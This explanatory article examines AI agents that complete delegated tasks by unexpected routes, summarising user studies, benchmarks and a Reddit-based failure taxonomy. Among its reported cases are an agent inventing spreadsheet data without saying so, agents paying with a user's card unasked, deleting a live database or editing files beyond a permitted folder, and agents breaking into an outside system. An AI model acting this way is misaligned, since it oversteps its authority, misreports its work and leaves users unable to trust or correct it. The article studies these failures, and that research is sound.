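# When an AI agent does a delegated task differently from how its user expected

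## What does it mean for an agent to take a route its user did not expect?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as clicking through a website, editing files or calling other software. A person using ordinary software chooses each operation, such as deleting a word or opening a page, whereas a person using an agent describes a result and the agent works out the operations. Sometimes the agent does what the person asked, and even does it well, but uses a method the person did not have in mind. The person may then lose confidence in it, stop it or finish the work alone. More people can now run into this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes handing whole tasks to an agent as increasingly common.

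### A flight booking, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book her a flight to Chicago for a Thursday conference. The flight must cost less than $400 and land before noon. This is *delegation*, because she gives the agent the authority to carry out a task, with some discretion over how. Mittal and colleagues consider that discretion unavoidable because people give short, loose instructions that leave most of the method open. The traveller doesn't say where to buy the ticket, but if anyone had asked, she would have named the airline's own website, where she has an account and collects miles.

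The agent opens a price-comparison site, sorts by fare and follows the cheapest link to a travel agency the traveller has never heard of. The agency sells a seat on her usual airline for $310, landing at 11:10. An agent's *route*, or strategy, is the methods it uses and the order of its steps. Some researchers prefer the term "trajectory". *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, separates the outcome, such as a booked flight, from the trajectory, the sequence of actions that led to it. A route is usually less detailed than a log of clicks, since the traveller cares who sells her the ticket but not which filter the agent ticked first.

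Her *expected route* is the route or range of routes she would anticipate or accept. The airline's phone app or the booking site her employer uses would have been fine, but the unknown agency falls outside that range.

A user is watching her agent book a flight, and she presses pause when it starts to type her name into a travel agency's form. This is an *interruption*, meaning any act by which a user stops, pauses or speaks to the agent before it has finished. She types that it should buy from the airline instead. This is a *course correction*, meaning an instruction, edit or demonstration intended to change the rest of the route. The agent changes its plan (*replanning*) and opens the airline's site, which requires a sign-in. She would rather not share her password, so she takes control of the browser to sign in herself (a *takeover*), then returns control to the agent (a *handback*). Before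 paying, the agent stops and waits for her approval (a *confirmation point*). She gets her flight, but her *confidence*, meaning her belief that the agent will do the task acceptably if left alone, is probably lower than it was ten minutes earlier. Studies often measure confidence as "trust".

### The same goal by another method

The traveller never disagreed with the agent about the goal. *Strategy misalignment* is a gap between the agent's route and the route the user expected, while both pursue the same goal. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) uses a matching label to sort observations of 31 people, all new to agents, who tried two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. It applies "StrategyMisalignment" when the agent follows a different process from the one the user expected, and "StrategyAligned" when the approach matches the user's intent. One participant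 asked Manus for a slide deck and found it writing web-page code: "I wasn't expecting it to make the slides all in HTML!" Operator did something similar for another participant, who felt left out of the process and doubted that it would succeed.

Other faults can look much the same to the user. If the agent had booked the cheapest flight of the week, landing on Friday, it would have pursued the wrong goal. If it had got stuck on the airline's sign-in page, it would have lacked the ability to do the task. If it had added a $90 insurance policy, it would have exceeded the authority she gave it.

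Mittal and colleagues wanted to study how agents conduct themselves with delegated work, so they left pure limits of capability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, out of their collection of user complaints. Tests show that an agent can be good at a task and still do things outside it. *No More, No Less* (2026) gave agents working in a command-line terminal both useful cues and unrelated instructions. GPT-5.5 was the most capable at the tasks but comparatively poor at keeping to them, often doing the unrelated extras as well as the requested work. Claude Opus 4.7 kept to the task at a rate much closer to its capability. Authority is also separate from success. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) describe "delegation regret", in which users rate the output a success but object that the agent did something they would not have authorised.

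A stricter test comes from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026). An action counts as aligned if it meets three conditions:

- it serves the user's instruction, and not some other directive such as one planted on a web page;
- it has no unauthorised or undesired consequences;
- an observer can reasonably interpret it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the task.

An inefficient or even unsuccessful action can pass under this definition. On most readings, buying the ticket from the unknown agency can too, though one could argue about the lost miles. This seems a sensible definition for a system that has to catch bad actions before they happen, since a detector that flagged every surprise would keep halting the agent. But it doesn't cover the traveller's complaint.

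A real case can also be several of these at once. Say the agent went to the agency because it could not get past the airline's sign-in page, which is a lack of ability. The agency sells only to registered customers, so the agent opens an account in her name and stores her date of birth there, which she never authorised. She wanted a return she could move, but the fare does not allow changes, so the agent has partly missed the goal too. She sees a logo she does not recognise and cannot tell from the screen which fault it reflects. Depending on the fault, she might need to sign in for the agent, withdraw a permission, restate what she wants or just name the seller.

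### When the result is fine

Crossing the route with the result gives four cases.

| | Result acceptable | Result not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Route expected** | The agent buys the 11:10 arrival on the airline's own site. | The agent uses the airline's site but picks a flight that lands at 9 p.m. |
| **Route not expected** | The agent buys the 11:10 arrival through the unknown agency. | The agent buys through the agency, and the airline has no record of the ticket. |

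The hard case is the bottom-left cell, where the route is unexpected but the result is acceptable. One difficulty is that most tests of agents look only for faulty results, and here there is none. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that the grader for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, checks whether the agent's patch passes the test suite but not whether the agent debugged the problem by the method the developer had instructed. Likewise, an agent that passes its reading to a faster helper and returns a perfect summary gets the same score as one that read every source as instructed. In both cases the user stated the method, and tests are even less likely to detect a departure from a preference the user never stated.

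One could grade the route separately from the outcome. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper on software that judges agents' work, proposes a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent executed each sub-goal, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. This is an improvement, but the process score rewards competent execution, and the agent at the travel agency was competent. A grader could not score how well its route fit the traveller's expectation, because she had not told anyone what she expected.

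The table can sort a case only after the task is done. When the agency's page appears, the traveller can see the route, which gives her the row, but she doesn't yet know the result, which determines the column. She has to decide whether to interrupt based on the route alone. Her view of the result may also change after the booking is made. A booking that looked acceptable on Monday becomes a bad one two weeks later if the airline cancels the flight and sends her to the agency for the refund.

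An unexpected route may be better than the one the user had in mind. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The move surprised experts, but after detailed analysis they judged it excellent. A slide deck or a travel booking often has no outcome as clear as winning or losing a game of Go, so a user who stops every surprising route may never learn which ones she should have allowed.

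### Where the expectation comes from

How much the agent is at fault depends on where the user's expectation came from. In the Chicago case, the user had a method in mind but never stated it. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), a test built from three months of natural conversations in a reading and annotation tool, defines such "individual process preferences" as reusable, user-specific standards for how work should be done. Users often do not state these preferences in advance but reveal them when they correct an answer, make a follow-up request or describe themselves. A participant in the study by Shome and colleagues said that some needed details are obvious to a person but not to the AI, so the AI does not ask and the person does not think to mention them. An agent that uses a different method in such a case has broken no instruction, though it could have asked.

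The case is different if the agent first lists its steps (search the airline's site, choose a flight, pay) and the traveller approves them. If the agent then goes to the agency, it departs from a recorded plan. MANDATE, Mittal and colleagues' taxonomy of reported failures, puts departing from an approved plan and drawing up an unexpected plan in separate categories. An approved plan makes the mismatch easier to prove, but it does not settle every case. If the airline's site is down, the agent cannot follow the plan, and it is not obvious whether her approval covers the nearest substitute.

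A user's expectation may also come from habit. If an agent has booked her last five trips through the airline, she may assume it will book the sixth the same way. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) gives other examples of what a user may come to expect after several good bookings, such as that the agent will check baggage fees unasked or remember a trade-off she once mentioned, though nobody promised her this. She may also start checking only the summary instead of reading the full itinerary. If the system does not keep her preferences between bookings, it may then depart from them when she is no longer checking closely. Across the three models in *ProcessPrefBench*, providing relevant history made them act on users' preferences more often, but it also increased the failures in which they fabricated evidence.

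### One problem, several names

The literature has no single name for this. Mittal and colleagues use "agentic delegation failures" for any departure from the user's expectations about how the agent should carry out the task, including false progress reports and leaked data as well as unexpected routes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, distinguishes "instruction misalignment", where the agent did not correctly do what the developer explicitly told it, from "intention misalignment", where it did not infer what the developer meant. Aviation has an older, related term, "automation surprise". Pochampally and colleagues compare their findings with Sarter and Woods's work on cockpit crews, who were confused when the automation took correct but unexpected actions.

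The name a study chooses affects what it counts, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* records a misalignment only when the developer pushes back in the conversation, so it misses cases where the developer silently rewrites the code. It also excludes anything the agent started on its own initiative. By the same rule, the traveller's case would count if she paused the agent and typed a correction, but not if she closed the window and booked the flight herself.

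The nearest thing to a general concept is *process alignment*, which Terry and colleagues introduced in 2023. They begin with a cycle of three steps: the user gives input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses what comes out. Each step gets its own kind of alignment. Their example is a user who tells a coding assistant to write a to-do app:

- *Specification alignment* is agreement on what to produce. The assistant replies that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, and that users will be able to add and delete items.
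- *Process alignment* is agreement on how. The assistant describes which libraries and coding styles it will use.
- *Evaluation alignment* is help with checking and understanding the result, for instance by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage.

They define process alignment as the user's ability to control or influence how the AI produces the intended outcome. Control implies some way to observe or audit that process. They use the term "Process Gulf" for the differences between how a person and an AI achieve an outcome, and between the representations each works with. The gulf is wide for an image generator that starts from random noise, since no painter works that way. It is much narrower for an AI travel agent that works in a browser, since the traveller can at least read the pages it opens.

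A user can close the gap between the route they expected and the agent's route before, during or after the work. For correction afterwards, Terry and colleagues cite a spreadsheet tool by Liu and others that writes code, translates it into plain-language steps, lets the user edit those steps and generates new code from the edited version. Terry and colleagues also advise against agreeing on everything in advance, because letting the AI act and fixing the result can be quicker when a wrong action has almost no consequences.

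Process alignment concerns control, so it does not by itself establish whether a particular route was the one the user expected. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) restates the failure as users being unable to steer how a model reaches an answer. An agent without controls might still happen to buy from the airline, as its user expected, while a user who isn't watching can be surprised by an agent even if its controls are excellent.

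In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton of Columbia University adopt the three kinds of alignment (specification, process and evaluation) and add two that concern repeated use. Adaptation covers what an agent should carry forward from past interactions and what it should leave behind. Recalibration covers how people update their trust, expectations and behaviour as they learn what agents can do. *SPEAR* is a short position paper that reports no experiment, so its value lies in the distinctions it draws. In their version, process alignment includes when an agent should go ahead on its own and when it should check with the user, leave the decision to her or hold off, based on what she would prefer.

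Long and Chilton give another flight example, in which a user asks an agent to book travel to a conference. The agent finds a suitable flight and tries the company payment account, which has expired. It then finds the user's personal card saved on the booking page and pays with that without asking. It reports only that the flight is booked, so the user does not know whose money paid for it. In their analysis, the agent treated authorisation to book the flight as authorisation to choose how to pay.

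So the case belongs in the bottom-left cell only if the user would accept the charge, but the agent overstepped its authority either way. The question here is which decisions the agent may make at all, whereas Terry and colleagues asked whether the user can influence the method. A standing rule to ask before changing the payment method would have prevented the card problem. The traveller with the unknown agency had no similar rule because it had not occurred to her that she was handing over the choice of seller.

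## Why do agents choose routes that people do not anticipate?

The traveller's request set a price limit and an arrival time but did not specify a seller, so something other than the request determined where the agent bought the ticket. Several causes can lead an agent somewhere its user would not have gone, and more than one can apply in the same run.

### The instruction leaves the method open

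When an instruction leaves a choice open, an agent falls back on its defaults, which tend to favor certain options. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* tested four agents on replicas of well-known shopping, travel, restaurant and housing sites, using 14 tasks such as buying headphones or booking a flight from Chicago to Los Angeles. The researchers gave the agent only the task in some runs, and in others added a value or preference to serve, such as frugality or support for local businesses.

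Agents given only the task took fewer steps and tended to choose cheap or well-rated options. The headphones they bought were on average at the 9th percentile of price, and the milk at the 28th. Each figure comes from a handful of purchases, since there were only 55 such runs across all the tasks, but the agents' written reasoning also mentioned affordability often. An agent with this default sorts by fare even though the traveller had set a ceiling of $400, which a $390 ticket from the airline would have met.

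An agent's route also depends on what it finds on the web page, so a user can't predict it from her instruction alone. When the researchers added discount and bestseller badges, GPT-4o's average number of steps fell from 5.9 to 2.6 on tasks where it had a value to serve. Agents told to be frugal took the first headphones with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without one cost less.

### Agents write code where people use the screen

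A person who needs slides usually opens PowerPoint, while an agent is more likely to write a program that generates them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and agents did the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and making a company's landing page. Forty-eight freelancers with relevant experience, three per task, used any software they liked. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

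Raw recordings of this work are hard to compare because a person types a few words at a time, while an agent may write a whole file in one action. Wang and colleagues turned each recording into a *workflow*, a sequence of steps, each with a short stated goal. Their software cut the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a language model then merged the pieces that belonged together and labelled them. To compare two workflows, a model paired corresponding steps and people corrected the pairs.

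They measure similarity in two ways. The match score is the share of steps across both workflows that match a step in the other workflow. For example, if four of the six steps in a person's workflow and three of the four steps in an agent's are matched, the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Order preservation is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both workflows.

By these measures, the agents worked much as people do. The paper's main text reports an 83.0% match between humans and agents, with the order preserved 99.8% of the time. The appendix reports a lower match, 74.6%, across all human–agent pairs. The match was 84.4% when agents that reached the end of the task were paired with people who used no AI tools, so the main-text figure seems to describe the better-matched pairs. Pairs of human workers matched at 83.5%. An agent that can finish a job therefore goes through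 roughly the same stages as a person would. Design was the exception, with a 72.1% match that was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% the researchers treat as chance.

Within matched steps, agents and people often took different smaller steps. The agents' smaller steps matched those of people who also used programs 34.9% of the time, but matched those of people who did not only 7.1% of the time. The agents used programs for nearly everything, including visual work. To make the landing page, one agent drew it with a Python image library, another wrote HTML, and ChatGPT Agent called an image generator. In the design tasks, people browsed templates and moved elements around on a canvas.

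Wang and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at editing symbols than at adjusting pixels, and much of what these models train on is code. Writing code is also fast. On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The participant in Shome and colleagues' study who was surprised to find Manus making slides in HTML was probably seeing how it normally works. But a user may want a file she can edit in PowerPoint, and Wang and colleagues report that agents often failed when converting between formats.

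The models tested are old by now, so the success rates (84.6% for people and 47.3% for agents) are a poor guide to current agents. The match score can also overstate how alike two routes are, because it compares the labels on the steps. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mentioned when they departed from the user's instruction, so a label often just repeated it. One step was labeled as extracting data from five receipts, but the agent had made up the five entries.

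### Training rewards the result more than the way to it

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final output, as it does in many tests of agents, training doesn't reward the agent for taking the route a user would expect. It may even reward a bad route if the scoring method doesn't distinguish good outputs from ones that only look good.

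In one of Wang and colleagues' more worrying cases, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which is trivial for a person. It could not read the images, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible numbers and did not mention it. They think that training which rewards producing an output, with no checks along the way, may reinforce this behaviour. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* makes a milder version of this argument, that common fine-tuning methods implicitly reward finishing in few steps, so an agent stops at the first option it can justify.

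Both explanations are plausible, but they are conjectures, because neither group trained the same model under two kinds of reward to see whether its routes changed. An agent pursuing a result can also go much further than a user would expect. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, on agents that, during testing, broke into an outside company's system to pursue an assigned goal.

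### An obstacle forces a new plan

Sometimes an agent starts on the expected route and can't continue. In one of the writing tasks, the user supplied a set of 10-K reports, the annual filings that American public companies make to their regulator. The agent opened them but had trouble extracting numbers from the PDFs, so it abruptly switched to searching the web for 10-K reports and worked from different files. Because these filings are public, the switch may have only wasted time. If the user had supplied a company's private accounts, the same switch could have produced a report based on the wrong data.

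An agent can also return to its usual method when it meets an obstacle. ChatGPT Agent tried to use Figma, a design program with a visual interface, but spent many steps working out the controls and then went back to writing code. A user who checked only at the start would have seen the route she expected and missed the later change.

Wang and colleagues tested whether telling an agent how a person does the job would help in two tasks that agents had failed. They gave the agent that had invented the bill figures a human worker's workflow as a guide, and this time it viewed the bills one by one, extracted the data and completed the task correctly. In the other task, a data analysis, Manus had got stuck trying to find the files. The human workflow made no difference, but after a person fetched the files, Manus finished the analysis correctly. These are single demonstrations, but they suggest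 that describing the expected route only helps an agent that is able to follow it. If the traveller tells her agent to use the airline's site, it will still get stuck at the sign-in page if it has no password.

### Early instructions lose their hold

As an agent works, it adds each page it reads and each action it takes to the text the model processes, so the user's original instruction becomes a smaller part of that text. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* notes that memory limits can make agents lose earlier context on long tasks. A preference for the airline's own site, stated at the start, may have little influence by the time the agent has compared forty fares.

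The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. Wang and colleagues observed that people often went back to the instructions while working, particularly on long tasks, and that agents did not. They suggest that people may reread because they can't remember every detail, or because rereading settles what the next step requires before they make a false assumption. An agent that holds the whole instruction in memory doesn't need to reread to recall details, but rereading could still help it avoid false assumptions.

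An agent can also stop following an instruction during a short run. In one of the restaurant-site tests, an agent had to choose a coffee shop for a user who valued tradition. It wrote that it would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for more than four stars and picked the first result. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation in a run that short. The site had a ready-made filter for ratings, and the agent used a rating as a stand-in for tradition.

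### Measuring how far apart two routes are

Wang and colleagues compared routes by matching steps with similar goals. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead compared the actions themselves, in order, for online shopping. They asked 40 people to do two shopping tasks each, such as finding a monitor for under $400 or a waterproof jacket for a hike, using Amazon's conversational assistant, Rufus. They then built a "digital twin" of each person, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a description of that person's background, habits and shopping style, and had the twins do the same tasks.

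Overall, the twins' sessions resembled people's. People averaged 1.9 turns with Rufus and the twins 2.1, and nearly every session ended with something in the cart. But a twin chose the same product as its human only 1.3% of the time. The twins also clicked more of the recommended items and asked more follow-up questions. The average *normalized edit distance* between a person's sequence of actions and the twin's was 0.89.

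Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single changes that turns one sequence into another. A change can insert an action, delete one or replace one with another. Take two short shopping sessions:

- Shopper: ask a question, click a product, read reviews, add to cart.
- Twin: ask a question, click a related question, click a product, click a product, add to cart.

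To get from the shopper's sequence to the twin's, insert "click a related question" after the first action and replace "read reviews" with "click a product". No single change would do it, so the edit distance is 2. The usual way to normalize is to divide by the length of the longer sequence:

normalized edit distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence

The twin's sequence has five actions, so the result is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A value of 0 means the sequences are identical, and 1 means aligning them saves no changes. The real shoppers and their twins scored 0.89, so their sequences had very little in common.

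Some of that difference may come from length alone. The people averaged 27.3 logged events per session and the twins 10.3 actions. If Sun and colleagues compared sequences of about these lengths, turning 27 events into 10 would take at least 17 deletions, so the distance would be at least 0.63 even if every one of the twin's actions had a match.

The design also limits what we can learn from the study about delegation, because the twins were imitating customers who had not given them a task or judged how they did it. The result suggests that a detailed description of a person is not enough for an agent to reproduce her route, but it can't show that she would have minded the difference. Two human shoppers would not take identical paths either, and without knowing the distance between their paths, it is hard to know how much of the 0.89 is ordinary variation. Wang and colleagues' comparison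 is more informative here because it includes the score for pairs of humans.

A deeper problem is that edit distance treats every difference as equally important. Here are three ways to book the Chicago flight:

| Airline's site | Unknown agency | Employer's booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Open the airline's site | Open the agency's site | Open the employer's site |
| Search by date | Search by date | Load the saved trip profile |
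| Choose the 11:10 arrival | Choose the 11:10 arrival | Accept the suggested itinerary |
| Enter her name | Enter her name | Add the project code |
| Pay by card | Pay by card | Charge the company account |

The traveller had the airline's site in mind. The agency route differs from it in one of five actions, a distance of 0.2, and she stopped it. The route through her employer's site differs in every action, a distance of 1.0, but she would have been happy with it. A measure of expected routes would need to account for which differences matter to the user, and a log of actions doesn't contain that information.

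### Requirements the user does not know about

The traveller knew that she preferred the airline and didn't think to say so. In other cases, the user doesn't know what the task requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 logged sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them. According to the abstract, these could be inferred from the project, but the annotators also counted clues that appeared during the session, such as error messages, so an agent that only studied the project at the start would have inferred fewer.

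Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the request logs, payments that time out have usually gone through, and only the response was lost. If the agent does exactly what the owner asked, customers pay twice. A better agent reads the payment records first and makes sure each order is charged once. The owner might well be puzzled to see it reading old records when he asked for a retry module, so a surprising route can also mean that the agent has found something the user missed.

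TiGanEval, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. A group of AI agents builds each one from a task with complete instructions, extracting five requirements that a program can check. The group then invents a user who knows only some of these requirements and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. The agent being tested must be able to discover each missing requirement through a file, a record or an experiment it can run, but no file may state the requirement outright. Human experts review every task. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covers none.

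The agent can ask the simulated user questions, but the user can answer only from what he knows. When the agent submits work that fails, the user sees a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and sends a new instruction. The agent gets up to four submissions. For comparison, each model also gets one attempt at each task with the full list of requirements. The table shows, for each of five of the twelve models, the percentage of tasks in which it met all five requirements.

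| Model | Partial instruction, first submission | Partial instruction, fourth submission | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |

The eight strongest models lost 53 to 67 percentage points when given only the partial instruction. The twelve models included no Claude or Gemini models. Most of the later improvement came from the user's complaints. After the first submission, the strongest models fixed 37% to 59% of user-reported problems by the next submission, but they met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before anyone mentioned them.

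In Liu and colleagues' tests, the share of requirements that models met at the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points higher when they were told to treat the instruction as evidence than when they were told to treat it as the complete specification. TiGanEval scores the delivered work and does not measure how the user would feel about the route, which some planning methods do take into account.

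Liu and colleagues tested three models in a *plan mode*, in which the agent explores and writes a plan before carrying it out. None of the three completed more tasks than they did without it. The share of requirements met fell from 68.8% to 55.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 66.3% to 55.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It rose from 41.6% to 45.9% for GPT-5.6-Luna, but three repeat runs of that model without a plan averaged 44.7%, so the gain may be noise.

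Plan mode failed because the agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then followed it. In the payment case, such a plan might list a retry module, a limit of three attempts and a test for timeouts. The owner would probably approve it, since he doesn't know about the double charges either. The plan mode was one simple design, and a version that forced more exploration might do better.

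Liu and colleagues also read 100 failed runs from all twelve models to find out what went wrong. In 72 runs, the main fault was in how the agent handled evidence about the requirements. The most common specific fault, in 25 runs, was that the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and kept defending it across submissions. In 21 runs, the agent ran a test that printed the violation but never fixed the violation. In 10, it implemented the user's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it.

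## Which departures do users report, and how serious do they find them?

Mittal and colleagues searched Reddit for complaints about how agents had carried out people's work and sorted them into their taxonomy, MANDATE. They then asked 73 experienced users about the failures in the taxonomy.

### From 163,487 posts to 23 categories

The posts come from eight Reddit communities, including r/ClaudeAI, r/Cursor and r/LocalLLaMA, and date from January 2025 to June 2026. After removing deleted and non-English posts, the researchers had 163,487 posts by 82,951 people. They also looked for communities about using agents for research, writing or office work, but those had fewer than 100 members and little activity. The collection therefore leans heavily towards coding and probably misses complaints from other users, such as a traveller whose agent bought from the wrong website.

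To draft the categories, one researcher read posts in each community until they had found 15 that described a failure, for a total of 120. The team then used GPT-5.1 to look for failures the draft had missed in samples of up to 10% of the collection. They accepted six of its suggestions and stopped when a further round found nothing new, ending with 23 categories.

GPT-5.1 also classified the whole collection. A post counted if its author described something specific an agent did that broke the author's expectations about how it should do the task. General complaints and complaints about prices did not count. A failure counted even if the task succeeded, so the counted posts can include unexpected routes with acceptable results. The model copied out each relevant passage and gave it a category and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only labels with a score of at least 0.7.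 That left 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total, with 6,623 instances of failure, because about a third of the posts described more than one kind.

Two researchers checked the model by labelling 95 posts themselves without seeing its answers. On average across the categories, they agreed with 95% of the model's labels (precision 0.95), but the model missed about a third of theirs (recall 0.66).

The model may have missed more failures than this check found. Of the 95 posts checked, the model had already flagged 70, and only the other 25 were a random sample. If about 3% of posts describe a failure, 25 random posts would probably contain at most one, so the check had little chance of finding failures that the model had missed.

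### The complaints about the route

The largest group of complaints, 29.0% of instances, is about agents that kept running without making progress, wasted time or money, or stopped too early. In another 26.8%, the agent did not follow the procedure the user had given or expected, which Mittal and colleagues call "adherence failure". Misleading reports about the work make up 17.3%, and cases where the agent overstepped its authority make up 15.7%. The rest are about flattery, overconfidence, gaming a test or leaking information.

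Six of the 23 categories concern the agent's route, the last three of them only in part.

| Category | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution deviation | 11.5% | The user approves a plan, and the agent quietly does something else. |
| Planning failure | 1.8% | The agent keeps proposing unnecessary parts, such as a new email service when one already exists. |
| Environment adaptation failure | 0.5% | The payment system starts rejecting the agent's refund requests after a change of access keys, so the agent edits the refund records by hand and no money moves. |
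| Instruction violation | 13.0% | The user asks for two small fixes and no other changes, and the agent rewrites much of the project. |
| Resource inefficiency | 9.1% | The agent sends 50 items to a language model one at a time when a simple lookup would do. |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% | The user restricts the agent to one folder, and it edits files in others. |

The examples of execution deviation, planning failure and resource inefficiency each paraphrase one Reddit post. The other three come from scenarios that GPT-5.1 wrote for the user study, basing each one on 10 to 15 real reports.

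Execution deviation covers skipped steps, steps done in the wrong order and abandoned plans. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to stop an app from creating two kinds of notification. The agent's plan includes a small clean-up script that it says the user can run later. A few minutes afterwards, the agent runs a command that deletes everything in the live database. This is much more serious than the slide deck that Manus made in HTML, which only surprised the user.

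The planning failure scenario is much closer to the slide deck case. A user wants an agent to translate a long article by editing the file, but the agent plans to write several scripts to split up and process the text. Wang and colleagues found that agents normally work by writing programs, so this plan is probably the agent's default behavior.

The refund example fits awkwardly in a category for agents that fail to adapt, because this agent did change its method. It mistook a permanent change for a temporary glitch, and the method it switched to was worse than stopping.

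The last three categories in the table include some departures that concern the agent's route and some that don't. An instruction violation concerns the route if the user had specified a method, such as running the tests first, but a ban on touching other files limits the agent's authority. Resource inefficiency concerns the route when the agent picks a wasteful method, and less clearly when it repeats work it has already done. Installing extra software to finish the task is an unexpected route, but adding a feature nobody wanted enlarges the task. Mittal and colleagues do not divide the categories this way. The first three categories make up 14% of all instances and all six make up 43%, so the share that concerns the route is probably between those figures.

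### A share of complaints is not a rate

About one in nine of the failures in the collection was an execution deviation. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so we don't know how often agents deviate across all tasks. People also tend to post about what is strange, damaging or infuriating, and may not bother to report a plan that was only needlessly complicated. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 41% said they often encountered over-engineered solutions. Planning failure, the category that includes needlessly complicated plans, made up only 1.8% of the failures reported on Reddit.

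Measuring how often departures occur requires examining runs whether or not anyone complained. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Wink*, applying classifiers to about 43,000 runs of Meta's internal coding agent. The agent failed to follow instructions in 15.95% of runs, made changes nobody had requested in 6.62% and got stuck in loops in 5.21%.

At Meta, failures to follow instructions were three times as common as loops. On Reddit, agents that ran on without progress had a slightly larger share (15.4%) than instruction violations (13.0%). The two sets of categories don't match exactly, and many of the Reddit users run small models on their own computers, and these models may get stuck more often. People also tend to post about loops that use up a day's usage allowance.

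### Fewer complaints about adherence

Adherence failures fell from 31.43% of reported failures to 20.65% between January 2025 and June 2026. Mittal and colleagues report an average fall of 0.93 percentage points a month, although the difference between the first and last values averages about 0.63. Termination and resource failures rose by an average of 0.60 points a month. The researchers tentatively suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them larger tasks, which leave more room for waste.

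Nanda and colleagues' comparison of two models at Meta fits this account. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% of runs against 18.69%) but got into loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%).

The Reddit trend alone does not show that agents now keep to the expected route. The adherence share would also fall if people complained about adherence as much as ever and complained more about cost. By contrast, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports that in logged coding sessions, misalignments per user message became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them violated the developer's explicit constraints. That analysis has no category for running on without progress, so its shares are not directly comparable with Reddit's.

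### What 73 users had experienced

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents frequently, most of them in software engineering or research. Participants first described a time when an agent had not worked as expected. Each then read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words for each of about five of the 23 failures. For each failure, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they were to delegate similar work again. Between 14 and 17 people rated each failure.

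Before reading the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading them, at least one rater per category said they had experienced that kind of failure. For example, 13 of 16 raters had encountered an agent that answered criticism with excessive apology or flattery, which nobody had mentioned at the start.

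How often people recalled a failure was almost unrelated to how many had experienced it (the rank correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The order of the categories on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many people had experienced them, with a correlation of 0.03. A developer who fixed the failures users complain about most might therefore miss the ones that affect the most users.

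The experience figures are also rough. If 8 of 15 raters have experienced a failure, the share among all such users could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The figures also count someone who met a failure once the same as someone who meets it every day.

### How serious the failures seem

On a severity scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the highest ratings to agents that got around a security control (4.24) or exposed private information (4.14). They gave the lowest to agents that were wrong about their own tools (1.83), asked for permission needlessly (1.93) or stopped too early (2.35). Mittal and colleagues identify these five categories as significantly more or less severe than the rest, and none of them is among the six route categories. With so few raters, only a large difference would have been significant, so users may still find some kinds of unexpected route much worse than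 others. Even with more raters, an average for execution deviation would not be very informative, because the category includes both a skipped check and an erased database.

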